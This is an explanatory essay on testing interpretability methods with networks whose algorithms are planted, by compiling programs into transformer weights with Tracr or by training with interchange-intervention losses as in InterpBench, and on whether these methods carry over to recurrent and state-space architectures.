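# Testing interpretability methods on networks with planted algorithms, in transformers and in other architectures

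## What a planted-algorithm testbed is and what it is meant to check

A planted-algorithm testbed is a set of neural networks into which researchers have built a known algorithm, so that they can check interpretability methods against it. Interpretability is the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Its mechanistic branch looks for the algorithm inside the network by identifying which parts are involved, what each of them computes and how the results combine. Researchers have many methods for doing this, but they mostly lack a way to tell whether a method has given the right answer.

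Explanations of trained networks are hard to check because nobody wrote the algorithms they describe. Training adjusts a great many numbers until the outputs are good, and the resulting algorithm comes without documentation. So when a method returns an explanation, such as that four components detect a repeated name and suppress it, there is no record of the true mechanism to compare it with. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that this also makes it hard to validate procedures for checking explanations. A valid procedure must tell true explanations from false ones, but nobody has the true explanations for the networks people care about. Some researchers have used explanations that earlier authors worked out by hand as the standard, but Gupta and colleagues think these take a lot of work to produce and may be unreliable. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues,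 2023) had already identified the lack of ground truth as what was holding the field back. A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues), still lists shared benchmarks among the open problems and suggests tasks with known circuits as one way to build them.

### Networks and circuits

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers that training fixes, and its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a particular input. Many networks take a sequence as input, such as the words of a sentence, and their architectures differ mainly in how information gets from one position in the sequence to another.

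In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each position has a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head weights the other positions it may draw on and adds a weighted average of what it extracts from them. The other main component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each position separately.

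A recurrent network processes a sequence one position at a time and carries a fixed-size vector, called the state, from each step to the next. The update is hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the input at step t and hₜ is the state after that step. The state must hold any information from earlier steps that later steps use.

A state-space model is a recurrent network with a linear update, hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ. In Mamba, a recent and widely studied example, the update rule itself depends on the current input, so the network can retain some items and discard others. Convolutional networks have no such state. They apply the same small filter at every position, so each layer combines only nearby positions, and it takes several layers to combine information from distant ones.

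Any of these networks can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges. The graph of a recurrent network has a fresh copy of the components at every time step. A circuit is the part of the graph that carries out a given computation. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit for faithfulness by replacing all activations outside it with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, and measuring how well the circuit still reproduces the full network's output. This test is attractive because researchers can run it without knowing the correct circuit. But *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit analysis, points out that the result depends on the choice of replacement, and that a different choice can even reverse the ranking of methods.

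### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

A more demanding test compares the network with an explicit hypothesis about its algorithm. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab introduces the idea with a small network that always adds three numbers correctly. It has one hidden layer of three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum S1, keeps the third in a variable w, and then adds S1 and w.

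The conjecture is a tiny program that we can run. On the base input [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4, w is 5 and the output is 9. On the source input [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the program on the base again but replace the partial sum 4 with the 9 from the source, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14 instead of 9.

The same operation works on the network. To test whether L3 holds S1, the experimenter runs the network on the source, records the activation of L3, then runs the network on the base with the recorded activation pasted into L3. An output of 14 is evidence that L3 holds the partial sum. Other outputs would count against the conjecture: 9 if L3 plays no part in the addition, 10 if it holds the third number (1 + 3 + 6), and 15 if it already holds the whole total. The experimenter repeats the swap over many pairs of inputs, because a single pair proves little. With [2, 2, 7] as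 the source, for example, the first two numbers again add up to 4, so the swap leaves the program's output unchanged, and an idle neuron would pass the test.

This swap is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching or resample ablation. One runs the network on a base input while setting one site to the value it takes on a source input. A site is any place where this can be done, such as an attention head, a layer's output, a recurrent state at one time step, or a subspace of any of these.

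Subspaces matter because networks need not store one variable per neuron. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two hidden neurons hold two bits after a rotation by 20 degrees. Neither neuron represents either bit on its own, so swapping one neuron's activation would disturb both bits. To change a single bit, the experimenter rotates the pair of activations back, swaps one coordinate, and then restores the rotation. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention.

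They also make the underlying relation exact. Let L be the network and H the simple model. An alignment map assigns to each variable of H its own set of sites in L, together with a rule that translates the activations there into a value of the variable. Sites that stand for nothing go into a leftover set. H is a causal abstraction of L under this map when, for every intervention i on the aligned sites,

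τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

Here τ translates the state of the network into values of H's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on H. In words, intervening on the network and translating the resulting state gives the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on H.

In practice, the experimenter chooses the sites for the intermediate variables, then runs inputs through both models to determine how their values translate. The activation of L3 on [1, 3, 5] must translate to "S1 = 4", because S1 is 4 on that input. If another input produces the same activation but a different value of S1, no consistent translation exists, and H is not a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment map.

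Causal abstraction either holds or fails, which is too coarse a measure for most trained networks. The graded version is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of matched interventions after which the network and the simple model give the same output. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. With different inputs the two can differ, and the Stanford AI Lab reports that networks with perfect accuracy on a task can have imperfect IIA for a given algorithm.

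An IIA score applies to one particular alignment map, and a network of any real size has far too many possible maps to try them all, so researchers search for good ones. A low score may mean that the network does not implement the algorithm, or that the search missed the right sites. A high score does not show that the explanation is the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks that learn Boolean functions and are small enough for every candidate explanation to be enumerated. It found that several circuits could reproduce the behaviour of one network, several different algorithms could be causally aligned with it, and one algorithm could be aligned with different subspaces. If this happens in such small networks, a high score in a large one is weak evidence that no other explanation fits. When a network has a planted algorithm, experimenters can at least compare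 the explanation they find with what was planted and where, which they cannot do otherwise.

### Three kinds of known answer

Geiger and colleagues give an example of why it helps to know a network's algorithm in advance. In their task, hierarchical equality, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. They wrote by hand the weights of a small feed-forward network that implements this algorithm. The first four neurons of its first hidden layer stand for the first comparison, and the other four stand for the second. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs, plus 531,441 combinations in which each of the two comparisons takes its value from a separate source. Their accompanying code verifies that the network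 and the algorithm agree in every case.

The same network can also learn the task by ordinary training. Geiger and colleagues note that the weights then give no insight into whether the network implements the algorithm. A search method can find a rotation of a hidden layer under which the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This is evidence about the mechanism, but it doesn't independently check the search method, because the search itself determines where the two comparisons are said to be located. In the handwritten network, we could see if a search returned the wrong neurons.

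People speak of a "known answer" in at least three situations, and they differ in what exactly is known.

- **A mechanism compiled into the weights.** Someone writes a program and calculates weights that execute it, with no training at all. Tracr, the compiler of Lindner and colleagues, does this for transformers.
- **A mechanism forced by training.** Someone specifies a circuit and trains a network under a loss that penalises it whenever interchange interventions on the network and on the circuit have different effects. The transformers in InterpBench, the collection of Gupta and colleagues, come from a strict version of this procedure.
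- **A known task algorithm.** Someone trains a network in the ordinary way on a task that has a familiar solution. The correct outputs are known for every input, and the mechanism that training has produced is not.

Only compiled and forced mechanisms count as planted. A known task algorithm is easy to confuse with them, because the experimenter can write down the correct algorithm and the network gives the correct outputs. *Pando* (2026), for example, provides models trained on a known decision tree. The tree provides exact ground truth about behaviour, so Pando scores interpretability methods by how much they improve predictions of a model's behaviour on new inputs. This is a sensible measure, but the tree doesn't describe how the network computes its outputs, so it cannot show that a method has located the right components.

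One can measure how much a task leaves undetermined about the inside of a network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to output after every bit of a binary sequence whether the number of 1s so far is odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy on this parity task. The paper then used interchange interventions, which replace the values of some hidden units after a base prefix with their values after a source prefix. For example, the base prefix 110 has even parity, the source prefix 100 has odd parity, and both continue with 010. The correct final answer for the base is "odd", but if the swapped units carry the parity, the answer after the swap should be "even", as for the source. The paper computed the success rate of this swap for every set of units over all 512 combinations of prefixes and continuation,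 and looked for the smallest set that succeeds more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

These counts can differ even when the algorithm is the same, since two networks may both keep a single parity bit but spread it over different numbers of units. Still, this layout is most of what a circuit-finding method reports, and nobody could have predicted from the task and its solution whether to expect two units or four. Transformers vary in the same way. On a task of completing a sentence with the right name, He and colleagues found that GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, needs three attention heads at the same threshold, while five models of the same architecture, trained by another group, need two each. All six are at least 98.9% accurate.

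### The question for other architectures

These definitions are not specific to transformers. Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as any set of variables with a mechanism that determines each variable from the others. The definition includes cyclic models, and they apply the theory both to a small network and to a sorting procedure with infinitely many variables. An interchange intervention is as well defined on a recurrent state as on an attention head.

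The methods that use the definitions have been applied to a narrower range of architectures. Research on circuits began with convolutional image networks, but Barez and colleagues report that the methods in their survey were developed and evaluated mostly in transformer language models, and that many were built for residual streams, MLPs and attention. They consider it unresolved how recurrent and state-space models store information in their state, and how to trace causal effects from one update to the next.

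The parity networks show one way in which experience with transformers could mislead, because the same score on the same operation supports different conclusions in the two architectures. In a parity network, swapping all six hidden units at once is practically certain to succeed, because they hold everything the network retains of the prefix. Success therefore doesn't show which units hold the parity, or even whether they hold parity, since a state that recorded all three bits would also pass. Swapping one head's output at one position in a transformer still lets later positions get information from earlier ones by other routes, so success is more informative.

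*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied three techniques designed for transformers to two modern recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV. Most of the techniques worked, which is an encouraging early result. The study was motivated by recurrent models that had begun to match transformers of equal size, and by the possibility that future systems will use entirely new designs, which could now include ones proposed by automated searches or AI systems. But none of the three techniques searches for circuits. One steers a model's outputs by adding vectors to its activations, another reads out the prediction the model is forming, and the third extracts knowledge the model retains after fine-tuning to give false answers. Each can succeed without identifying the components that carry out a computation. Before anyone relies on a circuit that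 a method reports in a recurrent, state-space, convolutional or machine-designed network, there should be a way to check whether the method gives correct answers on that architecture. Can algorithms be planted in these networks too, and would a method's success on them be a reason to trust it on networks without planted algorithms?

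## Compiling a program into transformer weights

Whether a compiler like Tracr could plant algorithms in networks other than transformers depends on how much of it is specific to attention. The easiest way to find out is to trace how one small program is compiled into weights.

### RASP

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). They wanted an abstract description of transformers comparable to the one finite automata had long provided for recurrent networks, so RASP includes only operations that correspond to parts of a transformer.

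The basic objects are sequence operations, or s-ops, which are functions that take the input and return one value per position. Two are built in. On the input "xacx", `tokens` returns the input itself and `indices` returns the positions 0, 1, 2, 3. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from existing values at that position. On the same input, `tokens == "x"` gives 1, 0, 0, 1. Elementwise operations correspond to the MLP, which also processes each position separately.

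RASP moves information between positions only through two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, just as a transformer does so only through attention. `select` applies a yes-or-no test to every pair of positions and returns a selector, a table that marks which positions each position may draw on. `aggregate` takes a selector and an s-op and, for each position, averages the s-op's values at the marked positions. A selector corresponds to the attention pattern of a head, and the two operations together correspond to a whole head.

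The following program, `frac_prevs`, computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x", counting the current one:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the selector `prevs` selects that position and all earlier ones. Averaging `is_x` over the selected positions gives 1/1 = 1, (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3, and (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2.

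Weiss and colleagues worked out from a program how many layers and heads a transformer needs to run it, but they trained transformers of the predicted sizes rather than calculating the weights. On seven of eight tasks the best of these exceeded 99.5% accuracy, though often with attention patterns that matched the program only in part. Sorting is the clearest case of a network using a different method from the program. The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, yet transformers with one layer still averaged 99.0%. Their attention was spread fairly evenly over the input, which suggests that they counted how often each token occurs and read the sorted order off the counts, a shortcut that works when the alphabet is small. Ensuring that a network runs the program therefore requires setting its weights as well as its size.

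### From program to weights

Lindner and colleagues do this in six steps.

1. Trace the program into a graph. The inputs `tokens` and `indices` are its sources, the output is its end point, and every operation in between is a node. In `frac_prevs`, `tokens` feeds `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` feed the output.
2. Infer which values each node can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and on inputs of up to four tokens the fraction can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1. The rules for this are simple and may include values that never occur, but they don't miss any that do.
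3. Translate each node into a block, without regard to the others. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, and a `select` with its `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
4. Assign the blocks to layers. A block must come after everything it depends on, and attention and MLP layers must alternate. Finding the smallest arrangement is a hard combinatorial problem, so Tracr uses rules of thumb that give a correct but sometimes needlessly deep network.
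5. Build the residual stream by giving each variable its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others. The variable keeps that subspace through the entire network, even in layers that make no use of it.
6. Assemble the weight matrices. Tracr merges blocks that share a layer, splits each head into the four matrices that transformer code expects, and pads everything to matching shapes.

The compiler translates the program into an intermediate language called Craft, which Lindner and colleagues compare to assembly language, before producing the final matrices. In Craft, the dimensions of a vector space have names, such as `tokens:x` for "the token here is x", and blocks are defined by the names they read and write. For example, the MLP for `is_x` reads `tokens:x` and writes `is_x`. The names become rows and columns of numbers only in the sixth step, so a model in Craft doesn't depend on any particular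 transformer code.

The blocks come from a handmade library. An MLP whose inputs and outputs are categories works as a lookup table, and one that handles continuous numbers uses a piecewise approximation. The attention blocks use softmax, the function that turns a head's raw scores into weights that add up to 1. A selector either selects a position or doesn't, but softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Tracr approximates this by giving selected positions a score of 1 and the others 0, then multiplying all scores by 100. At the third position of "xacx", the first three positions then score 100 and the last scores 0. Each selected position gets a weight of almost exactly 1/3, and the unselected one gets about 10⁻⁴⁴.

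An attention head must also put its weight somewhere when the selector marks no positions. Tracr therefore requires a special token at the start of every input and gives it a score of 50, so that it receives the attention only if no other position is selected. This token also lets Tracr count selected positions, even though attention can only average. The head always includes the start token in its average and reads a 1 there and 0 everywhere else. If w other positions are selected, the head returns 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP recovers w from that value.

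The compiled `frac_prevs` network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of them hold the input embeddings, which include the codes for tokens and positions, a marker for the start token and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The program needs only one MLP followed by one attention head, but the architecture begins with attention and ends with an MLP, so two of the four layers do nothing.

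| Layer | Writes | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | nothing | – | – | – | – |
| MLP 1 | `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | nothing | – | – | – | – |

This table can serve as an answer key. If an experimenter uses "xacx" as the base and "xxcx" as the source, and swaps in the source's value of `is_x` at the second position after MLP 1, that value changes from 0 to 1 and the output must become 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4. A circuit-finding method that includes Attention 1 in its circuit is wrong.

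### What the compiler leaves out

Tracr can compile programs for every task that Weiss and colleagues describe, though a few of the programs needed rewriting because Tracr accepts only part of RASP and targets a simplified transformer.

The compiled networks are simpler than ordinary transformers in that they have no layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position according to its overall size before it enters a block. With layer normalisation, a 1 in the `is_x` dimension would reach the next block as some other number, depending on the rest of the vector.

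Attention blocks also require categorical variables for comparing positions. Each value has its own dimension, so the test in a `select` becomes a table with a 1 for every pair of values that passes. A head can still average continuous numbers, but they can't affect where it attends.

Tracr doesn't allow Boolean combinations of selectors, such as "select positions that pass test A or test B", when the tests use different variables. The obvious construction adds the scores of the two tests. A position that passes one test then scores 100 and a position that passes both scores 200, so softmax gives practically all the weight to the position that passes both, although `aggregate` should weight them equally. Lindner and colleagues prove that no choice of score matrix fixes this for two selectors with separate inputs, except for very limited kinds of test. A programmer can avoid the problem by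 first combining the variables into pairs, but two variables with ten values each then take up a hundred dimensions. Some cases have solutions that need fewer dimensions. For example, a program that sorts a list with duplicates can avoid the "or" by adding a small multiple of the position to each number to break ties.

RASP programs are also limited to returning one definite value per position. A language model returns a probability for every possible next token, and its circuits often work by raising or lowering some of those probabilities, which RASP cannot express.

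### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

A compiled block reads a few named dimensions and writes to a few others, so nearly all its weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of weight distributions confirms this for Tracr, and it seems to hold for weights set by design in general. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) rebuilt 21 of 24 published transformers whose weights a language model had written for language tasks, and found that 99% of the parameters were exactly zero. Most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two.

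Compiled networks also lack superposition, the storage of more features than dimensions in overlapping directions, because step 5 rules it out. Researchers believe that large language models use superposition extensively, and it is one of the main reasons why single neurons are hard to interpret. In a Tracr network each variable also lines up with particular dimensions, so one can read the computation directly from the activations. This makes inspecting dimensions one at a time much easier than in a trained network. Rotating the whole residual stream would hide the alignment, as Lindner and colleagues point out, but the variables would remain orthogonal.

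They tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. They added a single matrix W that projects the residual stream from its original D dimensions to a smaller number d. Every block writes through W and reads through its transpose. All other weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts W to minimise

error in the output + Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the output of layer i in the original network and ĥᵢ is the same layer's output in the compressed one. The second term is there to preserve the mechanism as well as the answers.

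For `frac_prevs`, six dimensions worked about as well as the original 14. When the model is compressed to eight dimensions, the variables that matter for the answer (`tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly keep their own directions. The codes for the tokens a, b and c disappear, since the program never has to distinguish them. The position codes end up in overlapping directions, which does little harm because only one of them is active at a time. Earlier work on superposition found the same pattern in much simpler networks.

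The result was less reassuring for a program that sorts numbers without duplicates. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original network (1 would mean the same direction). The difference came from one variable, the target position of each number. The compiled network represents it with a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed network seemed to have switched to a single dimension whose size gives the position. So even with every block frozen and a penalty on changes at every layer, training altered how the network represents a variable, and the compiler's labels no longer describe it exactly. This is a serious problem for a testbed, because interpretability methods are checked against those labels.

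The method may also produce little superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compressed Tracr networks for reversing and sorting sequences and estimated how many features they effectively use. The estimates settled at 12 for reversal, which Tracr had compiled with 45 dimensions, and 10 for sorting. They were the same for transformers trained from scratch on these tasks. Further compression reduced the number of features along with the number of dimensions until performance collapsed, and no network ever held more features than it had dimensions. This is compatible with the overlapping position codes in `frac_prevs`, because directions can overlap without outnumbering the dimensions. Superposition works best when most features are inactive on most inputs, but the variables of a short algorithm are nearly always in use.

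Compression removes the wasted dimensions and the neat alignment, but the heads and MLPs are still handmade and layer normalisation is still missing. Training more of the weights could bring the model closer to a natural network, but Lindner and colleagues note that this training would do less to enforce the intended computation.

### Later compilers

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language with loops, which RASP lacks. The compiled transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so the number of steps can grow with the input. Its program for parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence has an odd number of 1s, passes a bit along the sequence by one position per layer and flips it at every 1. ALTA also replaces Tracr's lookup tables, which need an entry for every combination of input values, with a short list of rules for the cases that matter. For SCAN, a task of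 translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, the variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, but the compiled MLP has fewer than 2,000 hidden units. The compiled networks still have no layer normalisation. When Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on parity in the ordinary way, none behaved like the step-by-step program. They failed on inputs with more 1s than they had seen in training, as one would expect of a network that counts the 1s and looks up whether the total is odd.

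*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) instead restricts RASP further, so that programs compile exactly into transformers with ordinary softmax attention, without the approximations that Tracr needs. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for setting weights by hand, ranging from arithmetic in MLPs to routing information with attention.

Other work puts compiled algorithms into existing language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained model, layer by layer, to take on the representations of a Tracr network. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) compiles a small trained network into layers added to a larger one. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, calculates circuits for six-digit arithmetic and adds them to two pretrained models without any training. These models normalise their activations, which Tracr models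 do not, so Sah's circuits carry a reference number alongside each value. Normalisation multiplies both by the same unknown factor, which can vary more than 250-fold, and the circuit uses only their ratio. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but it suggests that Tracr did not have to leave out normalisation. The circuit sits in dimensions added for it, well apart from what the model has learned, so it is no harder to spot than a Tracr variable.

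Language models can now also do the compiling themselves. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, in one reply and without running code. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero. Two models then translated the network back into Python from its weights and a description of the game, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. On handwritten digit recognition, for which nobody has a short program, Astra's networks reached 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote and revised transformer weights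 for 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication and edit distance. All 26 runs with the strongest model ended at 100% accuracy on new examples.

Goworek and colleagues suggest that such networks could make test cases for interpretability more varied. They would need more checking than Tracr's networks, because a language model may describe one mechanism and write weights that implement another, whereas a compiler guarantees that the weights carry out the program, up to small numerical errors. Compiled programs have so far been modest. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, lists program size and the variety of operations among the main limits of compiling into weights.

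### Which steps depend on attention

Lindner and colleagues write that supporting a different transformer implementation means redoing only step 6. This is plausible, but only if the target has heads and MLPs. Craft already specifies what each head and MLP does, and step 6 adapts that specification to a particular implementation.

If the target architecture has no attention, tracing the graph works as before because it depends only on the program. Inferring the possible values also works, as long as the input length is bounded. If a recurrent network reads inputs of unbounded length, a counter in its state has no finite list of possible values. The compiler must still respect dependencies when it assigns blocks to layers, but the layers follow the new architecture's pattern instead of alternating between attention and MLP. In a recurrent network, a block can also use a result from the previous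 time step. Separate subspaces are possible in any network that has vectors to divide, but in a recurrent network they must all fit in the state.

The compiler breaks at step 3. The MLP blocks can stay if the new architecture has MLPs, but it has no equivalent for `select` and `aggregate`. Someone would have to design new blocks that move information between positions in another way, such as by updating a state or applying a filter over neighbouring positions.

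New blocks alone would probably not be enough, because the source language, RASP, also assumes attention. Its `select` operation compares all pairs of positions at once, so reversing a sequence takes one comparison, which lets the first position draw directly on the last. A recurrent network that reads from left to right and must answer at every step cannot do this, because the first token it must output is the last one it reads. RASP also leaves out loops, because transformers cannot repeat an operation as often as the input requires. It therefore has no direct way to express what a recurrent network does most naturally, which is to repeat its update at every token. A language built around a state and an update rule would suit recurrent networks better, and in such a language `frac_prevs` could be written with two running counts. Shaw and colleagues mention state-space models as a possible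 extension of ALTA, but they did not build it.

A language model that writes weights directly doesn't need a source language, and *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) has language models design the network's structure as well. This approach still needs blocks that suit the network's layers, as Sah's circuits for two host models show. Granite 4.2 3B, from IBM, uses attention in every layer, and its circuit moves digits between positions with specially built heads. Qwen 3.5 4B, from Alibaba, has attention in only 8 of its 32 layers, and the other 24 are recurrent layers called gated DeltaNet. Sah had to design a different routing block for these recurrent layers, and the finished circuit uses none of the attention layers. It answered all 1,200 test problems correctly. But the new block sets the layer's decay so high that none of the previous state survives, and it fetches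 earlier values through a short convolution inside the layer that reaches back three positions. Because the circuit uses the recurrent layer as a convolution, it leaves open how to compile a program that uses the state as memory.

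## Training a transformer to implement a chosen circuit

Compiling guarantees that the network implements the algorithm, but it gives weights that no training run would produce. When Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix to make such a network more realistic, the network changed how it represented one of its variables. The opposite approach is to start from random weights and train all of them with a loss that depends on the network's mechanism as well as its answers. Interchange interventions make this possible because they score how well a network follows an algorithm, and training can raise that score.

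### Interchange intervention training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, called this interchange intervention training (IIT). The experimenter writes the algorithm as a simple model H, picks one of its variables V, and chooses a site in the network L to stand for it. For a base input b and a source input s, both models undergo the same swap, and the loss measures how far apart their outputs are:

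IIT loss = Σ Loss( H(b, V ← s), L(b, site ← s) ), summed over pairs b, s

Here H(b, V ← s) is the output of H on the base when V takes the value it has on the source, and L(b, site ← s) is the network's output after the matching swap. The target is the algorithm's output after the swap, which may not be the correct answer for either input. In the earlier addition example, with [1, 3, 5] as the base and the partial sum taken from [4, 5, 6], IIT would train the network to output 14.

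An ordinary training step works backwards from the error through the run that produced it, adjusting weights along the way. In IIT, two runs contribute to the output. The backward pass goes from the swapped site into the source run, where the site's value came from, and follows every other route back into the base run. Weights below the site can therefore receive two corrections. The one through the source run pushes the network to write V into the site, and the one through the base run discourages it from also sending V to the output by another route.

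If the loss is zero over all pairs, then H, with V as its only intermediate variable, is a causal abstraction of the network. No term of the sum can be negative, so every term must be zero. As long as zero loss means that two outputs agree, the two models then agree after every swap. The converse is false, since outputs can agree on the answer while the loss is positive. In practice nobody reaches zero loss or tries every pair of a large input space, so experimenters report IIA on a sample of pairs.

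Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes whether two inputs are both true. The algorithm copies the first input into V1 and the second into V2, then outputs "V1 and V2". The network has two hidden neurons, L1 and L2, meant to represent V1 and V2. With true as 1 and false as 0, L1 is 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and L2 is 0.05 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. The network outputs "true" when L1 + L2 − 1 is above zero.

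| Input | L1 | L2 | L1 + L2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Only the first total is positive, so the network is right on all four inputs. Now suppose L1 is swapped, with (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source. In the algorithm, V1 becomes true and V2 stays true, so the output should be "true". The network computes 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs "false". A "true" output depends on the small contribution that each neuron gets from the other input, and the swap removes it.

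With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables, there are 32 swaps. The answer should be "true" after eight of them, and the network gets there in only two. It is right after the other 24, where the answer should be "false", so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. Ordinary training has little reason to correct this, because no input produces L1 = 0.45 together with L2 = 0.50. IIT puts the network into that state and trains it there. A single update on this swap is enough:

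| Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First input to L1 | 0.45 | 0.5012 |
| Second input to L1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First input to L2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second input to L2 | 0.5 | 0.5512 |
| L1 to output | 1 | 1.0231 |
| L2 to output | 1 | 1.0256 |
| Constant | −1 | −0.9488 |

The same swap now gives about 0.13, and all 32 swaps succeed, although the loss is still above zero. The network is so small that no weight receives two corrections. The weight into L1 changes through the source run, and the weight into L2 changes through the base run. The two weights of 0.05 do not change because the input they multiply is 0 in the run that would have changed them.

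Geiger and colleagues developed their method to help networks generalise better, and its use for building testbeds came later. Two of their three experiments used convolutional and recurrent networks. In the third, they fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one artificial sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They planted a variable for the relation between the two verb phrases at the position of the first sentence's verb. When they planted it at layer 6 or later, both ordinary accuracy and IIA came close to 100%, but results were worse in the first few layers. A circuit may therefore be easier to plant in some places than in others. BERT also reached perfect accuracy when they instead trained it on extra examples built from the same algorithm, but its IIA stayed very low.

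### The gap that strict training closes

The zero-loss guarantee covers only the sites that stand for a variable. IIT never intervenes on the rest of the network, and Gupta and colleagues show how this can cause problems, using a three-node network that computes 3x + 2. Only one node belongs to the circuit. It computes 3x, the other two compute x and −x, and the network adds all three and a constant 2. Running the network on base input b and swapping in the circuit node's value from source input s gives 3s + b − b + 2 = 3s + 2, as the algorithm requires, so the IIT loss is zero. But swapping the second node instead gives 3b + s − b + 2, which differs from the correct 3b + 2 whenever s and b differ. A circuit-finding method that reported this second node would be correct about the network but would be scored as wrong, because the answer key lists only the circuit node.

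Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds interventions on the components that stand for nothing in the algorithm:

Strictness loss = Σ Loss( y_b, L(b, U ← s) ), summed over pairs b, s

Here U is a component outside the circuit and y_b is the correct answer for the base input. The answer should stay the same when U takes its value from any other input. A third term, the behaviour loss, trains the network to give the correct answer when there is no intervention.

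The strictness loss also has a loophole. It penalises a component for carrying information that affects the answer, but not for outputting the same vector on every input, even if later layers rely on that vector. Gupta and colleagues point this out, and add that the output needs to be constant only on the kinds of input in the task.

### How InterpBench was built

InterpBench contains 86 transformers. For 85 of them, Gupta and colleagues compiled a RASP program with Tracr and used the compiled network as the simple model H. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench, a collection by Thurnherr and Scheurer. Each layer of H corresponds to the same layer of the network in training, each MLP to the MLP in that layer, and each attention head to a randomly chosen head in that layer. Tracr networks usually have one or two heads per layer and the trained ones have up to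 four, so the trained networks have spare heads that a method could mistakenly include in the circuit.

The compiled network labels 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs to make the training set for a program. For each batch, the original procedure updates the weights three times, once for each loss. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they reached 100% IIA and 100% strict IIA on held-out inputs. Strict IIA is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Most models took between one and eight hours to train on a single GPU.

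There is a tradeoff between IIA and strict IIA. In a sweep over four tasks, strict IIA fell when the strictness loss had less than half the weight of the other losses, and IIA fell when the strictness loss had more than half. The best weight varied by task, from 0.4 for many tasks to 10 for `frac_prevs`. On some tasks, the outcome also depended heavily on the network's random initialization.

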